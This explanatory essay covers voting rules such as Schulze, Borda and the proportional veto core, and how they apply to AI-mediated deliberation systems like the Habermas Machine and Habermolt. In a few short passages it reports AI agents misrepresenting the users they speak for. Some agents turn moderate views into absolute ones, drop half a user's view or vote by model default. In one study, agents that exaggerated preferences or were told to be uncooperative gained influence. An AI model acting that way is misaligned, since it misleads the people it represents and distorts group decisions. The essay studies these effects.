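The method compares chains of head-to-head wins that lead from one option to another. A chain's strength is the number of voters who preferred the winner in its weakest win. One option finishes ahead of another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the other's strongest chain back to it.

In the 39-voter cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option has a chain to each of the others. The table gives each chain's strength in brackets:

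| Pair | Chain in one direction | Chain in the other | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B (25) | B beats C, C beats A (26) | B |
| B and C | B beats C (27) | C beats A, A beats B (25) | B |
| C and A | C beats A (26) | A beats B, B beats C (25) | C |

The final order is B-C-A, so B wins. Instant runoff elects A from the same ballots. C has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated and its 12 ballots go to A, which then beats B 25–14. Once C is eliminated, the fact that 26 of the 39 voters prefer C to A has no effect on the result.

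Every option in this cycle loses to another, and B wins because its defeat is the narrowest of the three, though A's supporters can complain that A beat B directly. The Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, because any chain leading to that option would have to end with a victory over it, and no option beats it.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to help groups find common ground on political questions. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how it uses voting at two stages:

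1. Each member of the group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
2. Another model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winning drafts. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.

Predicted ballots therefore eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts, and the members see the remaining four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the first stage as a simulated election. It adds that the machine produces a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

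The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. People often moved towards a shared position afterwards. The successful statements also reflected dissenting opinions, although Chooi and colleagues point out that this was true only on average. The Schulze method itself does not protect a minority, because a statement that 51% of the members rank first wins even if the other 49% rank it last.

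### Agents that write, rank and revise

In the Habermas Machine, people still write their own opinions and cast the final ballots. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents do both. By late May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it seems to have enough notes for. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements. After reading everyone's opinions, it can add a statement of its own. The Schulze winner becomes the group's current position, which can change at any time because the discussions have no fixed end.

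Agents that voted before a new statement was added haven't ranked it, so the site inserts it at the median position in each of their rankings, and they can move it later. This placement can decide which statement wins, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position.

Suppose the 39 voters in the cycle are agents, and someone adds a fourth statement, D. D enters every ballot at the median of the three existing positions, which is second place. It then beats A 26–13, B 25–14 and C 27–12, and wins before any agent has considered it. If D entered one place lower, it would lose to all three. The problem disappears once the agents rank D themselves. However, Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each discussion, which suggests that agents rarely go back to revise their rankings.

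### Changing the rule or changing the author

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement on the same ten discussions. The language models GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges. For each agent, a judge read the agent's opinion and notes, then chose between the method's statement and a plain one written by a single model from all the opinions. The first score is the share of these comparisons that the method won, so the plain statement scores 0.50 by definition. The second score, from 1 to 5, measures how close the statement comes to a policy that an official could carry out.

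| Method | Represents the agents (GPT, Claude) | Ready to act on (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank, Bradley–Terry | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank, Bradley–Terry | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |
| One model writes a plain statement | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes a statement, told to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |

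The second row uses the same statements and rankings as the first but replaces Schulze with a tally based on the Bradley–Terry formula. As with reward models, this tally gives the same ranking as the Borda count when every agent ranks every statement, so the two rows in effect compare Schulze with Borda. Switching rules changed the first score by only 0.05 with either judge.

Changing who wrote the statements had a much larger effect. When a single model wrote the candidates instead of the site's agents, with the Bradley–Terry tally used in both cases, the score fell by 0.33 with one judge and 0.52 with the other. Low and colleagues had expected it to rise, because an agent trying to get its own statement chosen might write something less representative. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, since the agents had written and ranked their statements over several weeks, while the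 single model wrote its 15 in response to one request.

The methods that did best on the first score did poorly on the second. A statement that every agent recognises as its own tends to be general, because naming an institution and a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. Telling a single model to be specific raised its practical score more than any change of voting rule did.

The results come from only ten discussions, and no users rated the statements. The two judges also gave the specific statement very different scores, 0.26 and 0.87. The 0.05 difference between two voting rules is small compared with that gap.

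### Do the agents write what their users think?

If many agents write similar options regardless of whom they represent, the vote counts one model's output many times. AI committees are weakened in a similar way when their members make the same errors, but here the agents may be missing differences between the people they represent.

Low and colleagues looked for this by measuring the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the opinions in each discussion. A higher value means the opinions are more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

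Using other models didn't seem to make opinions more distinctive. Users can connect agents that run outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions had a similarity of 0.747. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive either. But only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people willing to do one may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree.

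The site relies on users to catch mistakes. Each week, it emails each user about the recent action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose site-run agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted or may never have checked it.

Some of the few users who complained had agents that turned a moderate view into an absolute one. One of these users changed the agent's description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Other agents had left out half of what the user thought, and one had written in jargon that its own user couldn't follow. A correction can update the agent's notes for future discussions, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere, so users of more active agents have more old mistakes to find.

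### Which rule finds common ground?

Chooi and colleagues argue that a statement of common ground should meet a standard that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, the proportional veto core. It gives every group of voters some power to block statements, and larger groups have more. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and the group's share of the voters plus that set's share of all the statements is more than 100%. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives and that set contains more than 70% of the statements.

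The researchers score a statement by its critical epsilon, which is the largest amount by which any group's total exceeds 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank a statement first out of 100, and the other 49 rank it last. Those 49% of voters prefer 99% of the statements to it, so their total is 49% + 99% = 148%, and the critical epsilon is 0.48. Lower values are better, and 0 means that no group can block the statement.

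A simple procedure always finds a statement that no group of the participating voters can block. Suppose there are 20 statements and 19 voters. Each voter in turn strikes out the statement they like least among those remaining, which leaves one survivor. Suppose six of the voters all prefer some set of statements to the survivor. Each of the six struck out something they liked even less than the survivor, so none of them struck a statement in that set. The set can therefore contain at most 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 statements, or 65% of the list. The six are just under 32% of the voters, so the two percentages add up to less than 100% and the six can't block the survivor. The same argument works for a group of any size.

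To compare rules, the researchers had GPT-5 mini play 100 invented people, write a statement for each one, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each rule picked a winner using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, chosen at random, but the researchers scored that winner against all 100 people and all 100 statements. They did this 40 times for each of six political topics. The veto rule in the table is a version by Ianovski and Kondratev that treats all voters alike, so the order of voting doesn't matter.

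| Rule | Critical epsilon, abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

The five rules finished in the same order on every topic. On real ranked ballots, Borda again did best among the standard rules and plurality did worst.

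Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win with two or three first-place votes, even if everyone else dislikes it. The gap between Borda and Schulze is too small to matter much. With 100 voters and 100 statements, an epsilon of 0.01 amounts to a single voter or a single statement.

The veto rule was designed to meet the standard that the test measures, so its success is expected. Someone who thinks 51% of a group should get the statement they want has no reason to accept that standard. The standard suits a group looking for a statement that nearly everyone can accept, which is what the Habermas Machine is meant to find.

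### Should repeated drafts count?

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it is independent of clones. Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong property for model-written drafts. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters see as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that follows the majority and is independent of clones elects it, because the 99 summaries count as one option. Under the veto standard, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer all 99 summaries to it.

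But if an operator instructs the model to write 99 versions of the operator's own proposal and one alternative, just over 1% of the voters can block the alternative, however popular it is. Clone-proof rules are designed to prevent this kind of advantage. The veto standard is therefore only as fair as the mix of drafts, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find that mix broadly acceptable.

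Their mathematics also shows how many drafts a group needs. Statements with a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 always make up at least a tenth of what the model writes, so 16 independent drafts will include one at least 81% of the time, and 30 drafts at least 95% of the time. Identifying that draft is harder. Halving epsilon to 0.05 doubles the number of drafts needed to include a suitable one, but roughly quadruples the number of drafts and voters needed to identify one. Neither requirement depends on the size of the population. The guarantee covers only the kinds of statement the model tends to write, so it doesn't help with a good proposal the model never produces.

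### Can the model write a fair statement by itself?

A group could skip the vote and ask a model to write a common-ground statement directly. This worked fairly well in the experiment by Chooi and colleagues when the invented voters were politically mixed. On abortion, a model that saw the 20 statements and the rankings wrote a statement whose critical epsilon averaged 0.0030, compared with 0.0108 for the Schulze winner.

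The same approach failed when all the voters were conservatives. The average rose to 0.1980, slightly worse than a random statement, while the veto rule stayed at 0.0013. Giving the model descriptions of the voters instead of their rankings reduced the figure to 0.1065. The researchers had expected trouble because developers train models to suit the general population, so a model's idea of common ground may not fit an unusual group. Voting on a varied set of drafts at least lets the group reject the model's idea of common ground.

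Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that even if the final vote is fair, the model has the power of an agenda setter because it has already decided which ideas reach the ballot. They propose making the writing itself fair, a few words at a time.

In this method, a language model that has read one person's opinion estimates how likely that person would be to continue the text in each possible way. In an example with two people, one wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. The statement "We should invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second, while a version that prioritizes solar scores 0.49 and 0.14. The method chooses the first statement because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the other statement's lower score, 0.14. For longer texts, it can't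 check every possibility, so it keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step.

Blair and Larson tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured how improbable each finished statement was under the model of the least satisfied person, where lower is better. Their search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine using the same language model. The search had an advantage because it directly optimized this measure. The model's estimates also correlated only fairly weakly with people's actual ratings of statements, so a better score may not mean a more satisfied person.

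### Agents that discuss instead of voting

Agents could also talk until they agree. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents interview the people they represented and then discuss AI policy in rounds. Another AI agent wrote a draft policy after each round, and the agents didn't vote.

At first the agents discussed written policies for governing large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 trials, which used invented people, the discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities. This produced disagreement because more money for one priority meant less for another.

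They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions, again with invented people, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40-30-20-10 and the group settles on four equal shares, a fifth of the money has moved and the match is 80%. The agents reliably shifted the budget towards the views of the people they represented, but some had more influence than others:

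- Agents with instructions to write longer messages had more influence, as did agents told to be less cooperative.
- Stating the person's preferred numbers helped. Exaggerating them also helped, but less than stating them honestly.
- Agents that spoke later in each round had more influence.
- Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models and Mistral Large the least.
- It made no clear difference whether an agent relied on logical arguments or on personal stories.

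None of these advantages reflects how many people share a view or how strongly they hold it. A final vote with one ballot per agent would stop long messages from counting directly, but a talkative agent could still shape the draft. If everyone learned to ask for a stubborn, wordy agent, the advantage might cancel out, but the discussions would probably get worse.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of setting a budget and rated their satisfaction with each on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 7.6 when people joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

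Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire after each process, but on the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half the satisfaction gap. The remaining difference in fairness was small enough to be due to chance.

"Directly" also has an unusual meaning here, because each person who joined a discussion was the only human among four AI agents, and some found it hard to keep up. The study therefore doesn't show how agents compare with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly divided when asked which of the two they would prefer.

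Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that theirs was "steamrolled". People whose agents argued more assertively were happier with being represented. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

The wider public seems more reluctant. In a 2026 survey of 1,007 people by the Collective Intelligence Project, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would be comfortable with one attending a meeting in their place. Just 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground an AI had identified.

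### When the rule matters most

A voting rule can change the result only if the voters disagree about the drafts. Agents that accept the first reasonable policy, as they did in the 1,000 trials, would probably elect the same policy under any rule. In the experiment with 100 statements, the gap between the best and worst rules was 0.086 for abortion and 0.011 for trust in institutions. So the choice of rule matters most when a divided group has many distinct drafts, and even then most of the gain comes from avoiding plurality.

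The drafting matters more when the drafts are nearly alike or all omit a popular idea. If all 64 of the Habermas Machine's drafts leave out a proposal that most members would have supported, that proposal cannot win on either the predicted ballots or the real ones. Letting members or their agents add statements, as Habermolt does, reduces this risk.

Any voting rule can fail if agents don't vote as their users would. Suppose 54 users prefer statement X to statement Y by 30 to 24, but 36 of their agents default to Y because the model favors it. The other 18 agents vote as their users would, and those users split in the same proportion as the whole group, so X gets 10 votes and Y gets 44. Y then wins under plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Schulze, and its 34-vote margin makes the result look more secure than the users' own 6-vote margin for X would have.
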